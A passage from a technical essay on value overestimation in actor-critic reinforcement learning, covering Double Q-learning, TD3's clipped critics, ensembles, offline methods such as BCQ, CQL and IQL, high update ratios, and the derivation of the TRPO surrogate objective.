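- **All actions are equally good in every state.** If the best action leads the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the errors cannot change the choice and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias close to the maximum in navigation, where many moves lead to similar places, and a bias near zero in board games, where few moves are good.
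- **The errors are independent across actions.** Errors that all actions share raise or lower every estimate together and give the maximum nothing to select.
- **New errors of the same size enter at every backup.** A learner with a separate table entry for each state and action can average noise away, and Q-learning then converges to the correct values under standard conditions. An approximator with limited capacity may always keep some error.
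- **Episodes never end, and every target uses one real reward.** Targets that contain more observed rewards rely less on the inflated estimates.

Dependence between the errors reduces the bias but need not remove it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that for $m$ equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have mean square $C$, the maximum estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, however the errors depend on each other. For ten actions and $C=1/3$, the variance of the uniform errors above, the bound is about 0.19.

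The errors can also arise without noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten equally good actions, using a different set of sampled states for each action. In almost every state, the highest of the ten fitted values was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but overestimated more, because it fitted worse between the samples.

### When the inflation does harm

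The bias of 81 in the ten-action example does no harm because it is the same for every action in every state. In practice, as van Hasselt and colleagues note, overestimates differ between states and actions. For example, actions that end the episode are usually free of this bias, because their target is just the last reward and includes no estimate of the next state's value.

Thrun and Schwartz analysed a task in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Discounting means that an agent should reach the goal quickly. Suppose each maximum adds an excess $c$. The action that enters the goal is correctly valued at 1, but the action one step earlier is valued at $\gamma(1+c)$. If $\gamma>1/(1+c)$, the earlier action looks better than entering the goal, so an agent beside the goal prefers to step away and come back.

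With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, $c$ is 0.067 and the limit on $\gamma$ is 0.9375. At $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated values far from the goal would approach 6.6, although no policy can achieve a return above 1. Long tasks require very accurate critics even without accumulated errors. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should be expected to fail if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.009, even when the values of all later steps on the path are correct. This calculation assumes a worst-case environment, and many real tasks tolerate larger errors.

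Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.98. Averaged over eight runs, their best approximator learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. This failure alone does not prove that overestimation was the cause, because a high discount factor can make learning harder for other reasons. But they also inspected the value estimates, and those from one of the less successful approximators were often 10 or more above their targets.

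Two decades later, van Hasselt and colleagues looked for the same bias in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network. They trained it six times on each of six Atari video games and compared its estimates with the discounted returns that the learned policies earned. By the end of training, the estimates were consistently higher than the returns, sometimes by a very large factor. In two games with extreme overestimation, the scores dropped when the overestimation began. The games were deterministic, so randomness in the environment could not explain the errors.

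### An actor that follows a gradient

DDPG's actor takes small steps along the critic's slope instead of computing a maximum over actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that these steps can also select for errors, although this is less obvious than with an explicit maximum.

Start from a policy $\pi$ and imagine two updates of the same small length. One follows the critic's gradient and produces $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true action values, which the learner does not know, and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Averaging over the states that $\pi$ visits gives

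$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big]$$

The left inequality holds because a function rises fastest along its own gradient, so a small enough update along the critic's gradient raises the critic's estimate at least as much as any other update of the same length. The right inequality holds for the same reason, applied to the true values. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate on average at $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic's estimate for the updated policy is at least as high as the true value.

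The middle condition can easily fail. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the critic's estimate is exact for the current policy, and the true value rises by 1 per unit of the parameter while the estimate rises by only 0.5. After a step of 0.1, the critic predicts a gain of 0.05 but the real gain is 0.1, so it underestimates the new policy's value. For updates whose length depends on the size of the gradient, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger condition, that the critic matches the true value on average all along the true update direction.

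Actor updates still lead to overestimation on average, even when the critic's gradient errors average zero. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $g+b$ the critic's, where the error $b$ averages zero over many possible critics, and let the actor move by $\alpha(g+b)$. To first order, the estimate rises by $\alpha\|g+b\|^2$ and the true value by $\alpha\, g\cdot(g+b)$. The average difference is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2$, which is positive unless the critic's gradient is always right. For example, let the true slope be 1 and the critic's slope be 0 or 2 with equal chance, with $\alpha=0.1$. The critic with slope 0 causes no update. The critic with slope 2 causes a step of 0.2, which raises the estimate by 0.4 but the true value by only 0.2. Errors that make the critic's slope steeper move the actor further and so have more effect on the average, much as taking a maximum favours positive errors.

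The proof covers only one actor update, with the critic held fixed, and it gives no size for the overestimate, which could be zero. It does not show that the bias accumulates over training or that the true return falls. It also evaluates both updated policies with $Q^\pi$, the value of taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one. This value can differ from the new policy's own return.

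Fujimoto and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, both in the physics simulator MuJoCo. DDPG's critic gave estimates clearly above the returns from 1,000 test episodes. The researchers plotted this gap but did not report its size in numbers, and they measured it on only two tasks, with an algorithm that most developers have since replaced. The results are good evidence that the bias occurred in practice in 2018, but little evidence of its size in current learners.

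### From one inflated target to the next

The updated actor supplies the actions for the critic's next targets. In DDPG, the target for a stored transition from $s$ to $s'$ is $r+\gamma\hat Q(s',\pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the action the actor would now take.

If the critic overrates some action in $s'$, the actor shifts towards that action, and the targets for transitions into $s'$ rise. Once the critic fits these targets, it also overrates the actions that lead to $s'$, and perhaps similar actions in similar states. The actor then shifts towards those too. The error can spread through the critic in this way before the agent has tried the action that was first overrated.

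Fujimoto and colleagues tested the actor's part in this loop on Hopper. They ran DDPG with and without target networks, the slowly updated copies of the actor and critic that it normally uses to compute its targets. When the policy was fixed, the critic's values converged to similar levels either way, but fluctuated more without target networks. When the policy was learning from the critic, the values diverged without target networks. Bootstrapping was present whether the policy was fixed or learning, so the divergence depended on the actor's response to the critic's errors. This is why TD3 uses target networks and updates the actor only once for every two critic updates.

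### Choosing with one critic and evaluating with another

The maximum is biased because the same errors affect both which action is chosen and how highly it is valued. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt proposed using two sets of estimates from separate data, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. An error in the first set can still cause a bad choice, but it does not raise the estimate from the second.

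van Hasselt proved that this double estimator gives, on average, exactly the true value of the chosen action. If the learner sometimes chooses a worse action, that value is below the value of the best action, and in this sense the method underestimates. The three-option table gives an idea of the size. At distance 1 the chooser misses the best option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 whenever this happens, so a double estimator falls short of the best value by at least 0.27 on average. The ordinary maximum exceeds the best value by 0.54 minus the same shortfall, i.e. by at most 0.27. For estimating the best achievable value, the double estimator is therefore no better here. It is much better for estimating what the learner will actually get, which is what the return gap measures.

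The method also needs two critics, and each learns from only half of the data. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version for deep networks, avoids this drawback by using the existing target network as the second critic. On the six Atari games, its estimates were much closer to the measured returns than DQN's, and its training was more stable. Double DQN changes nothing else in DQN, so its better scores on several games are good evidence that overestimation had been hurting the policy.

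Double DQN's correction did not work well in actor-critic learning. The actor changes slowly, so the critic and its target network stay too similar to act as independent estimates, and Fujimoto and colleagues found about as much overestimation as with DDPG. Training two separate actor-critic pairs worked better but left some overestimation, because the critics shared a replay buffer and used each other's values in their targets.

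### The minimum of two critics

TD3 instead takes the lower of two critics' values in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min\big(\hat Q_1(s',a'),\,\hat Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Fujimoto and colleagues call this clipped double Q-learning. Both critics learn from the same target, but the actor is trained using only the first. If the first critic overrates an action and the second doesn't, the target uses the lower value. On Hopper and Walker2d the method greatly reduced the overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that it converges to the optimal values when the critics are tables and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

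Taking the minimum of the critics can correct the bias or overshoot into underestimation, depending on how strongly the learner selects for errors and how independent the critics are. The table again uses uniform errors between −1 and 1, with $\gamma=0.99$ and new errors at every backup. The learner picks the action using the first critic, and each entry is the bias once the values have settled.

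| Target | Ten equally good actions | Only one action available |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of one critic | +81 | 0 |
| Double estimator, independent critics | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of two independent critics | −1.5 | −33 |
| Minimum of two identical critics | +81 | 0 |

With ten actions, the first critic usually overestimates the chosen action, so the minimum is nearly always the second critic's value and the bias almost disappears. With one action, there is no selection bias to correct, but the minimum of the two errors still averages −1/3, which bootstrapping compounds to −33. An actor that takes small gradient steps lies between these columns. Two critics that make the same mistake give no protection, which is a concern when they share a network design, replay buffer and targets.

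Fujimoto and colleagues accept the underestimation because they expect it to spread less than overestimation. The actor moves towards actions the critic overrates, so their inflated values enter later targets, whereas it avoids actions the critic underrates. If the learner minimises a predicted cost, it selects underestimates, so the higher estimate is the cautious choice.

Their tests of TD3 with and without the minimum, over ten runs per task, show how much the benefit varies:

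| Task | Average return with the minimum | Average return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 9,533 | 9,793 |

The difference on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between runs. Another comparison suggests that the minimum can lower the return there. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the minimum to their re-tuned DDPG, the return fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah but rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant.

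### Larger ensembles and truncated quantiles

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good the options are. The noisier the estimate, the further the correction pulls it towards the prior. With the right prior and noise level, the corrected estimate for the chosen option is no longer too high on average. A deep critic provides neither the prior nor the noise level, so most algorithms use the disagreement between several critics as a rough measure of uncertainty.

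The minimum of two critics already does this. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, write it as the average of the two values minus half the gap between them, and describe a more general estimate:

$$\hat Q_\beta(s,a)=\frac{\hat Q_1+\hat Q_2}{2}+\beta\,\frac{|\hat Q_1-\hat Q_2|}{2}$$

Setting $\beta=-1$ gives the minimum, 0 the average and +1 the maximum, and values in between give intermediate degrees of pessimism. The penalty accumulates through bootstrapping. If two critics differ by 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, training on the minimum lowers the estimated return by about 50 compared with training on the average.

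Averaging ten critics with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error to about a third, and the bias of a maximum over equally good actions shrinks in proportion. Taking the minimum of all ten is far more pessimistic. For independent normal errors with standard deviation one, the minimum averages −0.56 with two critics, −1.16 with five and −1.54 with ten. The algorithm REDQ therefore trains a large ensemble but takes the minimum over a small random subset, so adding critics to the ensemble doesn't make the estimates more pessimistic. The extra critics require more computation, and errors that all of them share remain.

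Truncated quantile critics allow finer control over pessimism through the number of high estimates the learner discards. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns as a list of quantiles, instead of a single average. With five critics and 25 quantiles each, the learner might pool all 125, discard the highest ten, and use the average of the rest in the target. However, a high quantile can reflect real luck in the environment as well as critic error, so truncation undervalues an action that occasionally earns a very large reward, even if the critics predict its returns perfectly.

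### How pessimism can suppress exploration

Pessimism about reward also affects which data the agent collects. Suppose both critics value a familiar action at 5, while for a rarely tried action one says 4 and the other 8. Averaging the critics values the rare action at 6 and favours it, but taking the minimum values it at 4 and favours the familiar one. If the rare action is really worth 6, a learner that uses the minimum may never correct its estimate, because it avoids the action and so doesn't collect the data that would bring the critics into agreement. As Fujimoto and colleagues argue, avoiding underrated actions stops their errors from spreading, but it can also preserve those errors.

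Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, encountered this problem when they shrank the actor in SAC, which also normally uses the minimum of two critics. Small actors are attractive for robots because only the actor has to run after training. On simulated control tasks, the researchers cut the actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights and left the critics unchanged. Performance fell, the critics overfitted more, and the actors chose less varied actions.

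To separate the effect of the actor's capacity from that of its data, they trained a full-sized actor on data that a smaller actor had collected. The smaller the collecting actor, the worse the full-sized actor performed. Conversely, the smallest actor generally improved on the most affected tasks when it learned from a full-sized actor's data. Poor data therefore explained much of the drop in performance.

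Mastikhina and colleagues then replaced the minimum of the two critics with their average or maximum, in both the critic's targets and the actor's objective. This restored much of the small actors' performance in SAC. On a task where a one-legged robot has to hop, a small actor trained this way sometimes beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The gains were smaller in DrQ, a related algorithm that learns from camera images.

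They attribute the original loss to value underestimation, but the evidence for this is less direct. In their measurements, critics trained with small actors gave lower values than critics trained with full-sized ones. However, a worse policy also earns less, so these lower values need not be below the true return. Removing the minimum improved performance, which shows that less pessimism helped these learners, whether or not their critics had underestimated the return.

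Nauman and Cygan keep the pessimistic targets but add a second actor to collect data. Their algorithm, Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic (DAC), trains an optimistic actor on a high value estimate and a pessimistic actor on a low one. The optimistic actor chooses actions during training, so the data tends to include actions on which the critics disagree. The pessimistic actor supplies the actions for the critic's targets and is the policy that the developer evaluates. A penalty keeps the two actors similar, because the pessimistic actor learns poorly from data too unlike its own behaviour.

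In tests on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten runs each, DAC reached the final performance of the best competing method in 60% of the environment steps. It took about 15% more computing time than SAC. Nauman and Cygan found no more overestimation in DAC than in the pessimistic algorithms they compared it with.

In tests on 15 of the tasks, DAC scored lower when its optimism was less restricted. A version that used only the optimistic actor, for both exploration and exploitation, scored 8% of the full method's result with two network updates per environment step and 17% with sixteen. Removing the penalty that keeps the actors similar reduced the score to 42% and 77%, respectively.

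A fixed level of pessimism, such as taking the minimum of two critics, is therefore unlikely to suit every task. DAC adjusts its optimistic actor's level of optimism during training, and the levels it reached differed between tasks, although its level of pessimism stayed fixed. More pessimism makes sense when the agent has few chances to test an overrated action. Agents that learn only from a fixed dataset have no such chances, and they often use stronger forms of pessimism.

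## When does new experience correct the critic, and when does it not?

An agent that keeps acting in its environment has some protection against an over-optimistic critic, because it takes overrated actions more often and their returns correct the error. Suppose the critic values an action at 8 when it is really worth 5. The actor makes the action more likely, the agent takes it more often, the returns average 5, and the next critic updates lower the estimate.

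Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this process corrective feedback. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes the same process in agents that learn a world model and can revise it using episodes from their own policy.

New experience can fail to correct the critic for four reasons. The agent may be unable to collect new data, or may collect it so slowly that the actor changes substantially before any arrives. Old data may outweigh new data when the critic is refitted. The critic's training targets may also contain the same error as its estimates.

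### A critic that extrapolates

A simple example has one state and an action $a$ between 0 and 3. The true value is $a$ up to $a=1$ and $2-a$ beyond it, so the best action is 1. The critic is a straight line fitted only to data from actions between 0 and 1, which $\hat Q(a)=a$ fits perfectly.

| Action | Critic's value | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
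| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

Held-out data from the same range would not reveal the problem, because the critic has no error there. An actor that follows the critic's slope moves past the best action and ends at 3, the worst action available. If the agent can't act in the environment, it never collects the data that would correct the critic.

If the agent can act, the damage depends on how soon it acts. Suppose the actor starts at 1 and moves by 0.1 per update. An agent that acts after every update first tries 1.1 and earns 0.9 instead of the predicted 1.1, so it loses little reward in discovering the critic's error. An agent that makes 20 updates between actions first tries 3.

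The new data must also change the fit. Suppose the replay buffer holds many old actions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of the buffer now consists of trials of action 3. Refitting the line by least squares gives a slope of

$$\frac{1-45p}{1+75p}$$

The slope stays positive until $p$ exceeds 1/45, or about 2.2%. With a million old transitions in the buffer, the agent must take the worst action about 22,700 times before the actor reverses direction. The actor then moves towards 0, because a straight line cannot represent a peak in the middle. A critic made of two straight pieces that meet at 1 would need only one trial of action 3 to become exactly right. The amount of new data a real network needs therefore depends on both the size of the buffer and how the network generalises.

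### Targets that contain the error

In a task with a single decision, the critic's target is the observed reward, so new data pull the estimate towards the truth. With a bootstrapped target, an error in the next state's value stays in the target however often the agent repeats the transition, so the correction has to come from later states.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine illustrate how slowly new experience can correct the critic, using a task shaped like a binary tree with seven states and rewards only at the leaves. Every episode starts at the root and reaches only one of the four leaves, so the leaf values, on which all the others depend, get the fewest updates. In a tree with ten levels of decisions, a random policy would reach any given leaf about once in 1,024 episodes. The critic also shares features between states, so a wrong update in one state can make a correct value in another wrong.

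They then trained neural-network critics on small tasks with every possible transition available, which rules out missing data as the explanation. With bootstrapped targets, the critic's error tended to grow for long periods in the states the policy visited most. With correct targets, the error in those states fell until training converged.

They also prove that for some tasks with $2^H$ states, Q-learning on the agent's own data needs at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds of fitting. At $H=100$ this bound is about 38,000 for $\gamma=0.9$ but only 2.7 for $\gamma=0.99$, so it is weak at the discount factors common in control. The experiments are better evidence that the problem matters in practice. Their remedy, DisCor, estimates how wrong each target is and trains mainly on transitions with reliable targets. On several robotic manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher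 than SAC's.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, for instance because trial and error with a real robot would be dangerous or expensive. The policy therefore collects no new experience that could correct the critic. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The critic assigns unrealistic values to actions that the dataset lacks, and these values enter its training targets whenever the current policy would choose such an action.

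A critic can misjudge an action for three reasons. The dataset may contain no data near that action. It may contain too few samples of a random transition to show how often each outcome occurs. And because the training loss weights each action by its frequency in the dataset, the critic may fit common actions well and the policy's preferred actions badly.

To measure the effect, they trained DDPG on three fixed or borrowed datasets for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot:

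- **Final buffer.** The dataset contained a million steps from another DDPG agent that had explored with a lot of random noise.
- **Concurrent.** Two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same growing buffer, but only one of them acted.
- **Imitation.** A trained expert supplied a million transitions.

In all three cases, the agent that could not act performed much worse than the policy that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The expert data did not help, because the agent soon chose actions the expert had never taken. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and data. The passive agent still performed far worse in every trial, while the active agent's value estimates stayed stable.

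*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduced this result with DQN on Atari games and called it the tandem effect. The active and passive critics gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million training steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. One would expect this if each critic has its own random errors and only the active agent tests the actions its critic overrates.

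Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. A generative model generates actions similar to those in the dataset, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one the critic scores highest. They proved that a tabular version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data if the environment is deterministic and the agent starts in a state from the dataset.

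### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

BCQ restricts the actor. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two years later, changes the critic instead. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

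Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $y$ is the bootstrapped target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution $\mu$ is close to the current policy or favours the actions with the highest critic values. The first term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, and the second raises the values of actions in the dataset.

For a critic with a separate entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the effect of one update:

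$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

where $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the action's frequency in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, the policy has the opposite preference, and $\alpha=1$. The update lowers B's value by 8 but raises A's by 0.9. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate falls by 7.1.

The guarantee of Kumar and colleagues has the same form. If $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability the critic's average value under the policy is no higher than the true one in every state in the dataset. The bound doesn't cover each action separately, so the critic can still overrate one, as it does A in the example. It also doesn't cover states outside the dataset, which the policy may reach once it runs. Dropping the second term of the penalty gives a more pessimistic bound that holds for every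 action.

The penalty depends on how common an action is, regardless of how good it is. Suppose that B's true value is 5 higher than A's. If the actor keeps following the penalised critic, it settles where the critic's estimates for A and B are equal, which in this example means choosing B 55% of the time. Its average return is then 2.75 higher than if it always chose A, whereas always choosing B would make it 5 higher.

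CQL nevertheless did well on the benchmarks of its time, often reaching two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. But when *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random behaviour for two simulated robots, its performance fell as the random share grew. The penalty may explain this, since it draws the policy towards common actions, but a larger random share can also leave fewer expert examples to learn from.

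### Following the critic's slope away from the data

BCQ and CQL are now mainly of historical interest, though later methods still aim to prevent the policy from exploiting untested value estimates. Current methods often use flow or diffusion policies, which generate an action by refining random noise in small steps. These policies can imitate complicated datasets closely, and the critic then steers them towards better actions.

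The critic may come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an action outside the dataset. IQL trains a state value $V(s)$ on the critic's values for the dataset's actions and penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, and underestimates are weighted 0.9 and overestimates 0.1, then $V(s)$ settles at 9. The target for the previous state uses $V(s)$, so it reflects the better actions in the data without a search over unseen ones.

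Even with such a critic, the steering can go wrong. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, left a trained flow policy unchanged and added the critic's slope to each refinement step at the moment of acting. They compared several places to measure this slope:

- **At the unfinished action.** This is cheap, but the critic has only learned about finished actions, so the input is out of distribution.
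- **Through all the remaining steps.** This uses a finished action, but it is expensive and very sensitive to noise.
- **At a predicted finished action.** Their own method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), jumps to an estimate of the final action in one step and takes the slope there.

On simulated manipulation tasks, using the critic's slope at unfinished actions produced final actions with the highest critic values, higher even than those from drawing many actions and keeping the one with the best critic value. These final actions were also the farthest from the dataset, and the method performed poorly. Among the other ways of measuring the slope, higher critic values were roughly associated with better performance.

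Bad guidance could also explain the poor performance, even if the critic is right. In a one-dimensional example with an exact critic, following the critic's slope at unfinished actions still led to a suboptimal final action. But if bad guidance alone explained the results on the manipulation tasks, the final actions should have had low critic values. The combination of high values, large distances and poor results points to exploitation of the critic. The same method beat QGF on the easiest of five environments in a separate test, so this does not happen on every task.

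QGF can over-optimise. Giving the critic's slope more weight helped in most environments, but too much weight could push actions outside the data and lower performance. When Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on a quarter or half of the dataset, performance fell on some tasks. Cutting the imitation policy's data in the same way made little difference, so the critic's data coverage mattered more than the policy's.

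### Choosing among sampled actions

Instead of following the critic's slope, one can draw $N$ actions from a policy that imitates the data and keep the one the critic rates highest. This limits how far the critic's errors can shift the policy, because an action with probability $p$ under the original policy has a probability of at most $Np$ after the selection. With 16 samples, an action the policy takes once in 10,000 decisions would be taken at most 16 times in 10,000. In the straight-line example, the best of 16 actions drawn evenly between 0 and 1 averages 0.94, and the critic predicts its value correctly. However, sampling would also miss a good action at 3 if there were one.

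Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, compared three ways of using one critic to train an agent that operates Android phones. The agent is a vision-language model that takes screenshots and instructions as input and outputs commands such as clicks. Its critic learned only from recorded interactions. REINFORCE here weights sampled actions by the critic's advantage estimates. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Digi-Q draws 16 actions and imitates the best one if that action's advantage is positive.

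| Training method | Success rate on web shopping tasks | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that collected the data | 25.0% | 0 |
| AWR | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| Best of 16 (Digi-Q) | 58.0% | 3.28 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% | 7.15 |

Digi-Q moved only slightly farther from the data than AWR, as measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ), but did about three times as well. Staying close to the data is therefore not enough by itself for good performance. REINFORCE moved much farther, and its results varied most between runs. Bai and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of poor actions made its training unstable. They did not compare the critic's values with measured returns, so we can't tell from this experiment whether REINFORCE exploited the critic. They scored success with another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which adds some noise.

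The same work shows that bootstrapped targets can be worth using despite their bias. A critic trained on observed returns reached only 37.5% with the best-of-16 method, apparently because the returns were too noisy.

None of these three methods differentiates through the critic, but Zhou and colleagues compared one that does, QGF, with sampling on their manipulation tasks. QGF beat the best of 4 samples and came slightly behind the best of 16, which needed far more computation. Combining QGF with 4 samples matched the best of 16. Following the critic's gradient therefore need not be worse than sampling, as long as the gradient is measured at realistic actions.

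### Many updates per environment step

An agent that can collect data may still update its networks faster than new data can correct the critic. Steps in the real world are slow and expensive, so developers often make many network updates for each one. At 32 updates per step, the critic and actor each change 32 times before the next observation arrives.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random samples on a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They updated SAC between 25,000 and 100,000 times on these samples alone, then resumed normal training. The critic's values started at a reasonable level but eventually became extremely large. The more updates the agent had made, the longer it took to start learning afterwards. Most agents recovered, but only after enough new data had undone the inflated values.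 An earlier study had reported that such agents lose the ability to learn.

The critic overestimated values even for states and actions in its training data. Ordinary overfitting would give accurate values there and poor ones elsewhere, so Hussing and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of optimisation. They suspect that it starts when the critic overestimates the values of unseen actions. These estimates enter the targets and cause large gradients. The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and may then amplify the divergence. Unseen actions do seem to contribute, because forcing the actor to stay near recorded actions greatly reduced the divergence, though it did not eliminate it. The evidence about Adam is preliminary.

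The proposed fix divides the output of the critic's hidden layers by its length, so that only the final layer can set the scale of the values. This completely stopped the divergence in the finger task. On a standard set of control tasks, the modified SAC with 8 updates per step performed as well on average as a version with 32 updates per step that regularly reset its networks and retrained them from the buffer. On tasks with a simulated dog, resets alone did no better than random behaviour, while the modified critic learned well with one update per step.

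Performance still dropped slightly between 8 and 32 updates per step. Resetting the actor reversed much of that drop, which suggests that the actor can be stuck even when the critic's values are sensible.

*MAD-TD* (2024) attributes the instability more to missing data, which leaves the critic with wrong values for unseen actions that the current policy would take. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate a small number of transitions with such actions. This stabilised training on the hardest tasks of the DeepMind Control suite, without resets or multiple critics. The two accounts are compatible, because unseen actions can start the inflation of values and the optimiser can amplify it.

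### Is overestimation a cause or a symptom?

If overestimation were the root of the trouble, remedies aimed directly at it should work best. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested this with more than 60 versions of SAC on 14 movement and manipulation tasks, with 10 runs each. They combined remedies from three groups:

- **For overestimation:** the minimum of two critics and two methods that adjust the level of pessimism.
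- **For overfitting:** general techniques for neural networks, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input.
- **For loss of plasticity**, a network's declining ability to learn from new data: periodic resets and two other techniques.

Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Once an agent used network normalisation or resets, adding a remedy for overestimation usually lowered its return. Taking the minimum of two critics helped on movement tasks but hurt performance considerably on manipulation tasks. No remedy was best on every task. Layer normalisation, for example, was essential for the simulated dog but did poorly on manipulation.

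Nauman and colleagues also correlated the three problems with performance across all their runs. Overestimation had the strongest link with low returns on both benchmarks, except on the dog tasks, where overestimation was highest but the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better. These correlations don't establish the direction of cause. Normalisation changes much more in a network than the bias of its estimates, so returns may have improved for other reasons while overestimation fell as a side effect.

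Overestimation seems to start as a symptom of a critic that fits or generalises badly. Bootstrapping and the actor then spread it, and the agent has to unlearn it before it can improve. Selection bias seems to be a separate source of overestimation. When Hussing and colleagues removed the second critic from their modified SAC, performance rose on a hopping task, but learning became unstable on some others.

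Newer results, including those of Mastikhina and colleagues on small actors, also suggest that pessimism is not always the right remedy. In the 2026 experiments of Zhou and colleagues, QGF did much better with the average of ten critics than with the minimum of two IQL critics. The two sets of critics were also trained differently, so pessimism may not explain the result.

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues also enlarged both actor and critic to 12.7 million parameters on one group of tasks. Performance fell for both QGF, whose actor only imitates data, and a rival method that trains its actor against the critic. QGF's performance fell less, while the rival could no longer complete the tasks, which suggests that the actor contributes to the problem.

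## Does the surrogate objective in TRPO and PPO track the true return?

TRPO and PPO discard their data after each round of updates, which avoids most of the problems caused by old data. But within a round, they still use the surrogate objective to evaluate a new policy with data from the old one.

### From an exact formula to the surrogate

The surrogate simplifies an exact result, the performance difference lemma of Sham Kakade and John Langford, from which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derive TRPO. For any two policies $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi$,

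$$J(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The new policy generates the episodes, and the old policy's advantages score the actions. Each advantage is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the old policy's state value. In the discounted sum over an episode, every $V$ after $V(s_0)$ cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the episode's return minus $V(s_0)$, which averages to $J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

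Grouping the sum by state gives

$$J(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the new policy visits state $s$. The learner doesn't know this frequency until it runs the new policy. The surrogate therefore uses the old policy's visits instead:

$$L(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s d^{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

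This is the only change. The formula still uses the new policy's action probabilities, and the learner accounts for them by weighting each recorded action by the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$.

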